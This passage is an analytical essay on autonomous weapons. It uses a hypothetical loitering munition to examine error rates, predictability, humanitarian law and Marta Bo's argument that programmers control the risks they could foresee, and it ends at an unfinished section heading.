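# Autonomous weapons and programmers' control: what development, testing, legal review and past use make foreseeable

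## What autonomous weapons are and why their behaviour is hard to predict

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Someone switches it on and sends it to an area or mounts it on a ship's deck, and its sensors and software then determine what it fires at and when. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. According to the international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed against incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980 and needs no operator input during an engagement, from search to firing.

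Most autonomous weapons have been used in easy settings. They fire at missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and a human supervisor can nearly always step in. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, is widening the range of targets these weapons can attack and places they can be used. A weapon can now look for vehicles on a road that farmers also use.

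Because no person approves each attack, much of the weapon's conduct depends on decisions people made months or years earlier, when they designed, trained and tested the software. Some lawyers conclude that these people keep control over the risks they could foresee. On this view, the extent of their control depends on how much anyone can foresee about such a weapon.

### The definition and its edges

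The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, both use roughly the definition above. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view. No treaty has fixed the wording yet, but in November 2026 the 128 states at a UN conference agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets the draft's definition if a person sets the parameters of the target, such as "armoured vehicles in this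 valley".

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however well it flies itself, because a crew elsewhere watches the video, picks the target and fires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person chose beforehand. For example, if an operator marks a particular tank and the drone steers itself into it after the radio link drops, the drone is still excluded because the operator selected the target.

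Software that only recommends targets is also not an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that both need the same oversight, because advice can shape a lethal decision even when the software doesn't carry it out. Their concern is reasonable, particularly when the person has only seconds to approve an attack. But that person can still refuse the recommendation, and an autonomous weapon strikes without that step.

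Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard view, oddly, counts landmines as autonomous weapons, because a mine "selects" whoever steps on it. The ICRC accepts this and treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, even though they contain no artificial intelligence. Mines are a useful case for thinking about prediction.

### From training images to an attack

The weapon in this example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a camera in its nose and a warhead behind it. Soldiers launch it towards an area, where it circles, and when its software finds an armoured vehicle, it dives into the vehicle. The drone and its figures are imaginary, but each step has a counterpart in real development.

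The team first decides, before writing any code, which vehicles count as targets. Tanks certainly do, but some armies build ambulances, which the law protects, on the same armoured hull as their troop carriers. If the team puts every vehicle with that hull into one class, the finished weapon cannot tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

Next the team gathers photographs, and labellers draw a box round each vehicle and type in what it is. They have to decide what to do with a burnt-out tank, or a bulldozer with steel plates welded to the cab. Someone also decides where the photographs come from. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a scenario in which a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), more generally traces unpredictable and harmful outcomes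 to poor, scarce or biased data.

The designers then train a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each photograph, the training program compares the network's answer with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. The designers choose how heavily each kind of error counts, so they could, for example, penalise mistaking a truck for a tank ten times as much as missing a tank. When they are satisfied, they freeze the weights and load them into the drone. Whatever rule the network follows is somewhere in those weights, because no one ever writes a rule like "tracks plus a turret means a tank".

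In flight, the network gives each object in view a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can safely be read as a nine-in-ten chance that the object is an armoured vehicle only if testing has shown that about nine in ten objects with that score are armoured vehicles, and only in scenes like those tested.

The firing threshold is the lowest score at which the drone may attack. Suppose testers show the network 500 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian trucks. With the threshold at 0.70, it accepts 480 armoured vehicles and 20 trucks as targets. At 0.90, it accepts 425 armoured vehicles and 3 trucks. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 therefore adds 55 armoured vehicles and 17 trucks to the accepted targets. Whoever sets the threshold has made that trade-off, even if they didn't think of it that way.

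People also write simpler rules by hand to work alongside the network. These rules determine how many video frames in a row must pass the threshold, what happens if the vehicle drives under a bridge during the dive, and whether the drone crashes, lands or flies home when it finds nothing.

Finally, an operator draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and launches the drone. Twenty minutes later, the drone's software gives a vehicle a score of 0.93 in ten successive frames, and the drone dives at it. The operator chose the area, the time and the type of target, but no person chose that particular vehicle.

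Fielded weapons divide the work between people and machines in much the same way. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes two of them. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. People built the library and set how close a match must be. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a mode closer to the imaginary drone. In this mode, software learns the features of a target type and looks for them through a camera. The machine does more of the work than in the Harpy, because it uses visual features as a proxy for the facts that matter in law.

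### The people behind the software

"Programmer" is shorthand for everyone who made the choices above. Algorithm designers pick the network and the penalties for error. Data labellers decide what the network is trained to treat as correct. Integrators connect the software to a camera, an airframe and a fuse, and a network can behave differently with a lens that its designers never tried. Testers choose the trial conditions and the pass mark. Other people issue updates, sometimes years later, and the old test results then describe software that the weapon no longer runs.

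Autonomous weapons from the same production line have practically identical software, so an error in one is present in all of them. Corvinák's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability* (2025) contrasts this risk with a single human operator's mistake, which has a smaller reach.

Team members, however, tend not to share what they know. A labeller may know that the collection held hardly any desert photographs, while an integrator may know that the customer is a desert state. If the two never speak, no one on the team can foresee the risk, even though it was foreseeable from what they knew between them.

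### Reliability, predictability and understandability

Reliability is how often a weapon performs as its specification requires. Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what it will do in a particular situation. Understandability is whether a person can say why it did what it did. People often use these words interchangeably, which makes a good test score seem to show much more than it does.

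The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* describes reliability as a concern with every complex system and predictability as a particular problem with autonomous ones. In a UNIDIR study, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) considers predictability together with understandability. He starts from the idea that a military AI system should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. He then asks how much of each quality a given use demands and how to assure it. His proposals include a common vocabulary and standard measures for grading both.

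The imaginary drone shows how much these properties can differ. At the 0.90 threshold it accepts 85 per cent of armoured vehicles. The team can state that figure with some confidence, but may not be able to say which vehicles will be in the other 15 per cent. The opposite is true of a weapon that fails whenever it rains. It is unreliable in a wet country, but anyone with a weather forecast can predict when it will fail and avoid using it then.

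Reliability also depends on a correct specification. If the specification puts armoured ambulances in the same category as troop carriers, a drone that strikes an ambulance has performed as specified. William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still do its task wrongly.

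Boothby's larger worry is that a system may reach right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce disastrous ones. Suppose most of the tanks in the training photographs stood on churned mud and most of the trucks on tarmac. A network could score well by recognising mud, and could then mistake a tractor in a ploughed field for a tank. Understandability therefore matters for predicting behaviour as well as for explaining an accident afterwards. A tester who knows the reason for a correct answer can judge whether it will hold somewhere else, rather than having to hope that the new place resembles the old one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how quickly performance can fall when conditions differ, even in ways a person would think irrelevant.

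Nobody can demand perfect prediction. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, the ethicist Wendell Wallach observes that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that predictability comes in degrees, which could in theory be expressed as a probability. A gunner doesn't know exactly where a shell will land, but the misses scatter in a familiar pattern around the point the gunner chose. The drone's misses need not cluster around any point, because it can mistakenly attack a vehicle several kilometres from the one its operator had in mind.

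### The system and the place

Predictability has a technical sense and an operational one, a distinction UNIDIR also used when it consulted experts on the subject. Technical predictability concerns what the software will do with a given kind of input, and operational predictability concerns what the system will do in a given place against a given enemy. A landmine is thoroughly understandable and has almost perfect technical predictability, since enough weight on the plate sets it off, but nobody can predict who will step on it or in which year.

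The drone allows a rough calculation. Keep the threshold at 0.90 and suppose, generously, that the test results hold exactly in the field, so that the drone accepts 85 per cent of armoured vehicles and 0.6 per cent of civilian trucks. Count how many vehicles would pass the threshold if each came into view once:

| Search area | Armoured vehicles accepted | Trucks accepted | Civilian share of accepted targets |
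|---|---|---|---|
| 10 armoured vehicles, 10 trucks | 8.5 | 0.06 | under 1% |
| 10 armoured vehicles, 1,000 trucks | 8.5 | 6 | about 41% |

The software and its error rates are the same in both rows, and only the traffic differs. Even a programmer who knew everything about the network would therefore need to know the traffic on the road to predict the results. The commander may know this, if anyone does.

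An autonomous weapon's behaviour is harder to predict if the weapon moves. The Dutch peace organisation PAX notes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the operator of a mobile weapon is less able to say where and when an attack will happen. PAX therefore wants limits on the area and duration of use. An enemy trying to fool the sensors also makes the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

### How a deterministic system can surprise its makers

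A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. The drone's network can be deterministic when its weights are frozen, so that replaying a frame of video produces exactly the same score. Even then, its makers don't know what it will do, for reasons unrelated to chance.

The plainest reason a neural network's behaviour is hard to predict is the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^307,200 different forms, a number with roughly 740,000 digits. Most of those images are meaningless static, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test. With a short hand-written rule, a programmer can reason about all the inputs at once. For example, a rule to fire only at objects longer than six metres will never select an object that measures five. A network's weights seldom permit that kind of reasoning,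 so the practical way to learn the network's output for an image is usually to run it on that image.

The threshold then turns small differences into large ones. A shadow across the bonnet may be enough to change a vehicle's score from 0.899 to 0.901, which makes it a target. The drone's own movements also determine what it sees next. If it launches ten seconds later, it may turn over a different street, meet a different vehicle first and attack that one instead. Although every step follows strictly from the one before, the makers could not have named the target in advance, because they did not have the video from the flight.

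The ICRC's earlier study defines predictability in a narrow sense, as knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in a broad sense, as knowing the outcome. The drone's makers have a good deal of predictability in the narrow sense and much less in the broad sense. They can forecast the rates of different outcomes if conditions resemble their tests, but not the outcome of an individual strike.

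If a weapon's software kept learning after launch, its programmers could no longer predict even the process it follows, because that process would change in flight. Lundgren and Wood think that such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces must carry out before fielding it, and they object to definitions that treat such learning as essential to autonomous weapons. That seems right, since a weapon's behaviour is hard to predict even when its software stops learning before launch.

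### What an attacker has to anticipate

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that states agree this law applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about how. Three of the law's rules matter most here, and all of them depend on some ability to predict what will happen.

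Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. To direct a weapon at something, an attacker needs a fair idea of what it will hit. The law therefore also bans weapons that attackers cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC says this ban covers autonomous weapons whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares their use to blind firing. The UN draft that Persi Paoli and colleagues describe contains a similar prohibition on weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited.

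Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must therefore forecast both the harm and the advantage. A drone may give the same confidence score to a tank in an empty field and to the same tank beside a bakery queue, even though the first strike may be lawful and the second unlawful.

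The main text on precautions in attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. To choose the less harmful of two weapons, planners need an estimate of what each would do.

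Lawyers disagree about when this forward-looking assessment must take place. The ICRC places it at activation, so before launch the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC concedes that this is possible only under strict limits on targets, place and time. Sari replies that verification concerns the particular object under attack, and at activation no object is under attack yet. A commander can establish that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but this does not settle whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. On Sari's argument, part of the duty must therefore continue after launch, and the machine has to carry it out.

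Sari has the stronger argument on verification, since nobody can check an object that has not yet appeared, but this advantage does not extend to proportionality. He accepts the common view that current systems cannot make the value judgements proportionality requires, and one of his remedies is a weapon that breaks off whenever an attack would call for such a judgement. He admits that this would make the weapon much less useful militarily, and the result is not far from the tight limits the ICRC wants. Both approaches require someone to predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC requires the commander to anticipate the strikes, while Sari requires the operator to be able to anticipate how the system will carry out its checks and to account for them afterwards.

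Much of the public debate combines these demands under the name "meaningful human control", the standard that people must understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to answer for it. Article 36, a campaign group, treats sufficient understanding of the system as one crucial part of that control, because people can't predict a system they don't understand. Sari finds the phrase too abstract to establish what compliance requires in a concrete case, and governments remain divided over it. For the drone, the standard would at least require the operator to know which vehicles the target class includes, what the error rates are and where testers measured them, and how many trucks use the road. The programmers have to supply all of this information except the number of trucks.

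## The argument that a foreseeable risk is a controlled risk

Programmers supply most of what an operator needs to know about an autonomous weapon, but when a machine kills the wrong person, people usually suspect whoever was using it. Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, gives a civilian example. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal accident investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, but only the driver was criminally charged.

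Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, thinks lawyers should look at programmers too. She argues that programmers can be criminally responsible for harm that happens long after the programming if it comes from a risk under their control, meaning one they could foresee and had a duty to prevent. She applies the same reasoning to cars and weapons.

### The steps of the argument

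For weapons, Bo's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programmers make decisions that shape how a weapon behaves in use.
2. The weapon's development, testing, legal review and past use reveal some of its risks beforehand.
3. A risk is under a programmer's control if the programmer could understand and foresee it, and if preventing it was part of the programmer's role.
4. Human control can therefore begin at the design stage and continue while the weapon is in use.

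Programmers clearly shape a weapon's behaviour, since they choose its target classes and set its firing threshold. The Asser Institute (2022), summarising Bo's work, says only that they "partly decide" how a weapon implements the law, which is a fair qualification because lawyers and officers also have a say. The premise about the four records is a modest claim about evidence, since Bo accepts that some risks cannot be predicted at all.

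The argument depends mostly on the step from foresight to control. *Are Programmers In or 'Out of' Control?* (Bo 2022), an earlier version, already included this step. Its abstract calls some risks "foreseeable and thus considered under the programmer's control". That inference needs support, because a weather forecaster can foresee a storm without having any control over it.

Bo relies on the idea of a function-related risk, which is a risk that a person's role obliges them to prevent. Someone who designs the recognition network is responsible for its errors but not for a faulty fuse. A limit like this is necessary because development teams are so large. The Asser Institute mentions that about 170 people worked on Google's self-driving technology. If foreseeability were enough for control, everyone on that team who could have spotted a fault would have been in control of it.

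The limit comes partly from Cupido (2021), who in *Causation in International Crimes Cases* separates the factual link between an act and a crime from the judgement that the crime should be attributed to whoever committed the act. Cupido thinks this judgement matters most when the accused was far from the crime, as programmers usually are.

### Tracing a weapon's behaviour back to a person

Bo also builds on the work of two philosophers. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that a machine must meet to count as under meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. If a commander would call off a strike because children were present, the weapon must also behave differently when children are present.

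The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The word "tracing" comes from philosophical debates about moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be too impaired to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still to blame for choosing to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases with several people and a machine. Their example is an airline pilot who normally defers to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency. The pilot ought to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will let a pilot do what duty requires. If the pilot skips the check and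 the system later leaves no way to avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to the pilot's failure to check. If the pilot did everything properly but the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility traces back to the designers.

Later work on design requirements kept both the moral and technical halves of the condition. *Meaningful human control* (2021), for instance, requires at least one relevant person to have "a proper moral and technical understanding". Bo keeps only the technical half. She quotes the words about understanding a system's effects and argues that, for criminal law, this requirement translates into the foreseeability of risks. She leaves tracking aside and relies on the duties of the person's role, where the philosophers require the person to know that others will hold them to account.

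The two versions give different answers in a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. The programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody trained them properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this weapon is outside meaningful human control, since no single person both understands it and feels responsible for its use. On Bo's test, the programmers control the risk if preventing it was part of their job, even though they don't feel responsible for it.

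Bo's version suits the law better, because a duty would be useless if it bound only the people who felt it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people in the chain who are both able and motivated to prevent harm. Their version is a better guide to what programmers will do, because programmers who believe a problem belongs to someone else are unlikely to fix it.

### Three grades of foresight

The list of four records comes from *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a UNIDIR report that describes common data problems in military autonomous systems, explains how they cause failures and considers what policy and engineering could do about them. Bo quotes the list as a set of places to look for information about a weapon's risks. She adds the question of which person could have known about those risks, and treats the answer as evidence of who was in control.

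The report is hard to use as support for this, because it describes some failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". In a UNIDIR press release (2021), Holland Michel went further and called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If they were unforeseeable in every sense, no programmer could foresee anything useful about them, and Bo's argument would not apply to any case.

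But a person can foresee a failure in more or less detail. Suppose a recogniser mistakes 2 in every 100 tractors for armoured vehicles. A programmer who knows that it sometimes confuses the two foresees the kind of failure, and one who knows the figure also foresees the rate. Nobody can foresee the instance at the design stage, because nobody knows then which tractor the weapon will attack or when.

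The rate alone supports some confident predictions. If errors are independent of one another, the chance that the recogniser mistakes at least one of *n* tractors for a target is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is about 18 per cent for 10 tractors, slightly better than even for 35, 87 per cent for 100 and 98 per cent for 200. A programmer who knows that the weapon is going to a farming district at harvest time can therefore be almost certain that it will mistake some tractor for a target, without knowing which one. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on the UNIDIR report, makes the similar point that designers have to accept that errors will happen without knowing exactly what they will be.

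This also answers part of an objection from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. The Institute argues in an essay that the designers of a learning system cannot foresee how it will act once it has left their care. The objection is serious for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, but much weaker for one whose weights are frozen. Someone who has measured a frozen system's error rate on tractors can see that there is a problem without knowing whether the system will get the next tractor wrong.

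An overall error rate can mislead if nobody checks which cases produced the errors. Suppose the figure of 2 in 100 came from a test on 200 tractors, of which the recogniser misidentified 4. Eight of the 200 had a front loader raised, with its arms sticking out like a gun barrel, and all 4 errors were among those 8. In a district where half the tractors have their loaders raised, the expected error rate would be about 25 in 100. Eight tractors are too few to be sure of this, but a competent engineer would know from the result to test more tractors with raised loaders.

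What programmers can do about a failure depends on how precisely they foresee it. If they know what kind of failure to expect, they can add photographs of loaders to the training set or exclude farmland from the operating conditions. If they know the failure rate, they can raise the firing threshold or tell the commander how many mistakes to expect. But to keep the weapon from hitting a particular tractor, someone has to see that tractor in time, and the programmers will not be present when the weapon is used.

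Bo draws on two other lawyers, Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, for the claim that programmers can control a weapon's specific behaviour as well as its general range of behaviour. This is most plausible when programmers work close to the fighting. Bo expects that they may have to update a weapon or change its target parameters shortly before or even during an operation, and she says the question then is what they could foresee about that attack. An engineer who loads a new target profile the night before, knowing that the search area is full of farms, can foresee much more than one who wrote the original code for a customer on another continent. Even so, the engineer can foresee only an error rate for that district on that day.

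### Where Bo places each risk

Bo offers a preliminary classification of the risks of autonomous weapons by cause. Errors in algorithm design are the clearest case of a risk within programmers' control. In her example of an autonomous drone, navigation is fairly simple because the drone only has to avoid obstacles. Releasing a weapon is much harder, because the software has to identify objects and may have to predict behaviour, such as whether a person is surrendering. Programmers must turn loosely worded legal rules into code, probably with help from military lawyers. Bo thinks the programmers could be criminally responsible if the weapon then misidentifies a target because its design was inadequate.

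She treats training data differently. She recognises that poor data can cause a weapon to misidentify targets, and that smoke and camouflage make good data hard to collect. But she makes responsibility depend on whether the programmer could have foreseen the failure, and assumes that for now programmers cannot foresee it.

She attributes labelling errors to people other than programmers, largely because she defines a programmer as a person who writes programs, which she admits is a simplification. If "programmer" also covers the people who label the data, their errors fall within programmers' control.

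Programmers and users share control over how an autonomous weapon is used. Programmers make some decisions in advance, users make others at deployment, and programmers can become involved again through late updates. Bo also mentions a disputed proposal for adjustable "ethics settings". Its supporters say these settings would give people more control over outcomes and make clearer which decisions were the manufacturer's and which the user's.

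Bo places communication failures outside programmers' control. If jamming or a technical fault cuts the link between the operator and the weapon, or between one weapon and another, Bo says the resulting harm may not be attributable to a programmer. This seems too quick, because programmers decide what the weapon does when the link is lost, even though they cannot stop an enemy from jamming it. They can specify, for example, whether a drone flies home or keeps searching for targets.

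Bo's answer on hacking and deception depends on the attack. In examples she takes from the UNIDIR report, an enemy might feed a weapon false data, disguise a target, or add subtle marks to an image that make the software badly misread it. She asks whether the programmer could have foreseen the type of attack and whether anyone could have protected the weapon against it. The question about protection is important because it concerns what was possible as well as what was knowable, and she doesn't ask it about the other risks.

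Finally, she argues that unpredictable enemy behaviour is outside programmers' control. Armed groups change their tactics to surprise each other, and the resulting data drift can make a weapon fail in ways that are hard to foresee.

### Two doubtful placements

The assumption about training data is the more important of the two, because so much of a modern weapon's behaviour comes from its data. Bo says that programmers do not yet know enough about data failures to have a duty of due diligence (taking reasonable care to find and prevent them), but that they may one day.

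Some of the best evidence against this comes from a later report she co-wrote at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. For the report, SIPRI invited 15 experts to a workshop in February 2025 and gave them hypothetical weapons to discuss. One was a loitering munition that attacked people but held its fire if it detected someone surrendering, which it recognised by arms held above the head. Several participants pointed out that people surrender differently across cultures. The report adds that surrender is so rare that datasets often lack enough examples of it. The experts foresaw this kind of failure from a description, when no such weapon had been built or had failed.

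The weapon's developers could have done the same. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, say developers need to consider a system's intended use while collecting and processing data. SIPRI says negligent selection, such as taking data only from Western media outlets, could breach the duty of due diligence. These are duties of states under international humanitarian law, so they do not directly contradict what Bo says about the crimes of individuals. But they make it hard to argue that a competent developer cannot know about data failures.

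Bo's caution still has some merit. SIPRI itself asks whether developers can be expected to foresee where a system will be used, particularly when a private company has built it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own needs. Such a developer may not know what the error rate will be in a particular place. But counting the photographs in a dataset often reveals its gaps, and a developer who finds 9,000 pictures of tanks and 12 of tractors has some indication of the kind of error to expect. It would be better to excuse programmers for not knowing the error rate in a place they could not foresee, but to hold them responsible for the kinds of failure that their own data reveal. Excusing all data failures would also give programmers a reason not to check their data.

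Bo's placement of the interface, the screen and controls through which a person supervises the machine, is also doubtful. Writing about cars, she says that a badly designed interface could cause a driver's failure to act and could even relieve the driver of responsibility, but that interfaces are arguably not among programmers' duties and so fall outside their control. She doesn't return to the point for weapons, where it matters at least as much. If a display shows a confidence score of 0.93 but doesn't mention that nobody has tested the recogniser among tractors, the operator has no reason to hesitate.

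Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the opposite view. They argue that because users must check that a system will let them act as they should, designers must build it in a way that doesn't make checking impossible or unduly difficult. Part of Bo's own chapter supports this view. She accepts that programmers' failure to provide instructions and warnings might contribute to a user's failure to intervene, and the interface is the natural place for a warning.

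Bo could reply that interface design is a separate profession, and that the person who trains the network has no say in it. That may well be true of a given team, but the risk then belongs to a different developer, who designed the screen before the weapon reached its user.

### Two engineers

We can test whether foreseeing a risk means controlling it by imagining two engineers who both work on the recogniser that confuses raised loaders with gun barrels.

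The first engineer notices the pattern in the test results, writes a memo about it and asks for three weeks to retrain the network. The programme manager reads the memo but ships the weapon on schedule, and some months later it attacks a tractor.

This engineer clearly foresaw the failure, but on Bo's test, whether the risk was under the engineer's control depends on the engineer's role. If the job was to report faults, the engineer did it, and only the manager could still prevent the harm. But suppose the job description requires the engineer to prevent recognition errors, while the company's rules let only the manager delay a release. The engineer then has both foresight and a duty, so the test wrongly puts the risk under the engineer's control, although the engineer had no means of stopping it. The test would also let a company shift responsibility to its junior staff by rewriting their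 contracts.

The argument leaves out programmers' power to act, though Bo has the material to include it. She cites Cupido for a theory that limits causation to "dangers that he creates through his activity and has the power to avoid", and her own conclusion refers to programmers' "sphere of influence". But she defines function-related risks by what people are obliged to prevent, and in a large organisation the people obliged to prevent a risk often lack the power to do so. The obligations themselves are also unsettled. Bruun and Goussac (2026) note in *Collaboration without over-reliance* that many people now want military AI to be "lawful by design", but that what this means in practice for the companies that supply it is still an open question.

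Power is also a matter of degree. The overruled engineer might still have been able to control part of the risk by putting a warning in the operator's manual or setting a higher default threshold. An engineer who could have done either and didn't has a weaker excuse than one who could only write the memo.

The second engineer never opens the testers' log, which has a picture of every false match, and so never notices the pattern. Reviewing the log is part of this engineer's job. Reading it would take an afternoon and fixing the fault would take a week, and the engineer has the authority to do both. The weapon goes into service with the fault.

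This engineer did not foresee the risk, but Bo's test still puts it under the engineer's control, because the test depends on what a programmer could have foreseen. The engineer also meets the tracing condition's requirement of understanding, since being in a position to understand is enough. In this the engineer resembles the pilot who skipped the check. Both results seem right, because the information and the remedy were available and it is fair to ask the engineer why neither was used.

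This does not make the tractors any safer, though. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which still uses the tracing condition, says the task of meaningful human control is to close a "control-gap". It means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable, and it contrasts this with finding someone to blame. Leaving the log unopened does nothing to close that gap. Bo's conclusion that human control continues into use holds for this weapon only in the sense that somebody is answerable for it.

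The second engineer had control without actual foresight, so control does not require it. The information does have to be available, since nobody can be blamed for failing to check a log that was never kept. But it need not be very specific. A programmer who expects only that something will go wrong can reduce the harm from unforeseen failures by limiting each flight to twenty minutes or having the weapon attack only warships. Bruun and Bo recommend such limits because users may not be able to check an autonomous weapon's targets after activation. Their example of a low-risk use is an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians.

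Foresight is also not sufficient, even when combined with a duty, because the overruled engineer could have foreseen the risk and had a duty to deal with it, yet been unable to stop the release. Bo's third premise should be that a risk is under a programmer's control if the programmer could have learned of it, had a duty to deal with it and had the power to reduce it. On that version, the programme manager who read the memo and the engineer who didn't open the log both controlled the risk to the tractors.

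## What development records reveal

The overruled engineer's memo and the unopened log are both part of a weapon's development record, the documents a team produces while building the weapon. Of the four records Bo relies on, this one bears most directly on programmers because they write much of it. It also exists before the weapon has hurt anyone.

### From requirements to change logs

A development record usually begins with requirements, which set out what the weapon must do. They reveal risks mainly through what they leave out. If the requirements for the imaginary drone don't mention ambulances, nobody on the team has a reason to make the network recognise them.

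A weapon's operating conditions are the places, weather, targets, surroundings and uses for which the team designed and tested it. Trouble is foreseeable outside those conditions, such as when a drone designed for open country in summer flies over a snowy suburb. A line in the manual that rules out farmland works only if operators follow it, whereas software that checks a map can block the launch. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Because such limits are only instructions to users, users can drop them overnight.

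Records of the training data and labelling rules indicate which mistakes the network is likely to make. If labellers had to mark burnt-out tanks as tanks, the drone may dive at a wreck while people are cutting it up for scrap. The records should also give the firing threshold, the tests it was based on and the name of whoever chose it.

The list of known defects is the best evidence of what people knew. Each entry has a date, and many also record a decision to ship the weapon anyway. The change log lists every update with the reason for it, so a reader can check whether the latest update came after the last test. AI tools now write some military code, and *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon introduced guidance on this in September 2026. Unless the log records who reviewed that code, nobody can later establish who could have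 caught an error in it.

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) recommend "pre-operational audit logs" in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy. The logs would document where a system's data, software and hardware came from and who worked on them, from before the Navy buys the system until the fleet receives it.

### A hazard analysis for the drone

In a hazard analysis, a team lists the ways a weapon could cause unintended harm, traces each to a cause, chooses a safeguard and estimates the risk that remains. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), similarly contains guidelines for minimising the probability and consequences of failures. The 2012 version listed causes including human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and cyber attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists.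 The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

A short analysis for the drone might look like this:

| Hazard | Cause | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks a tractor | The network mistakes a raised front loader for a gun barrel | Retrain on raised loaders and rule out farmland | Tractors also use main roads |
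| The drone attacks an armoured ambulance | The target class covers every vehicle with that hull | Give ambulances their own class and forbid attacks on it | Mud hides the red cross |
| The drone hits a different vehicle from the one it dived at | The target passes under a bridge and another vehicle comes out | Break off if the target is out of view for half a second | Two vehicles swap places faster than that |
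| The operator cannot call off an attack | Jamming cuts the radio link | Fly home when the link drops | The link drops too late in the dive |

To put numbers on the tractor row, suppose the team retrains the network, tests it on 200 raised loaders and finds 10 errors. The error rate for raised loaders has fallen to 5 per cent, from roughly 50 per cent in the earlier test. In a search area with 40 tractors, half of them with loaders raised, the expected number of false matches falls from about 10 to 1.

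One tractor per search is still far too many, so the team also rules out farmland. Tractors on main roads remain a risk, and someone with the authority to delay the weapon has to decide whether to accept it. Anyone who signs off on a remaining risk can hardly claim afterwards that it was unforeseeable.

### Gaps as evidence

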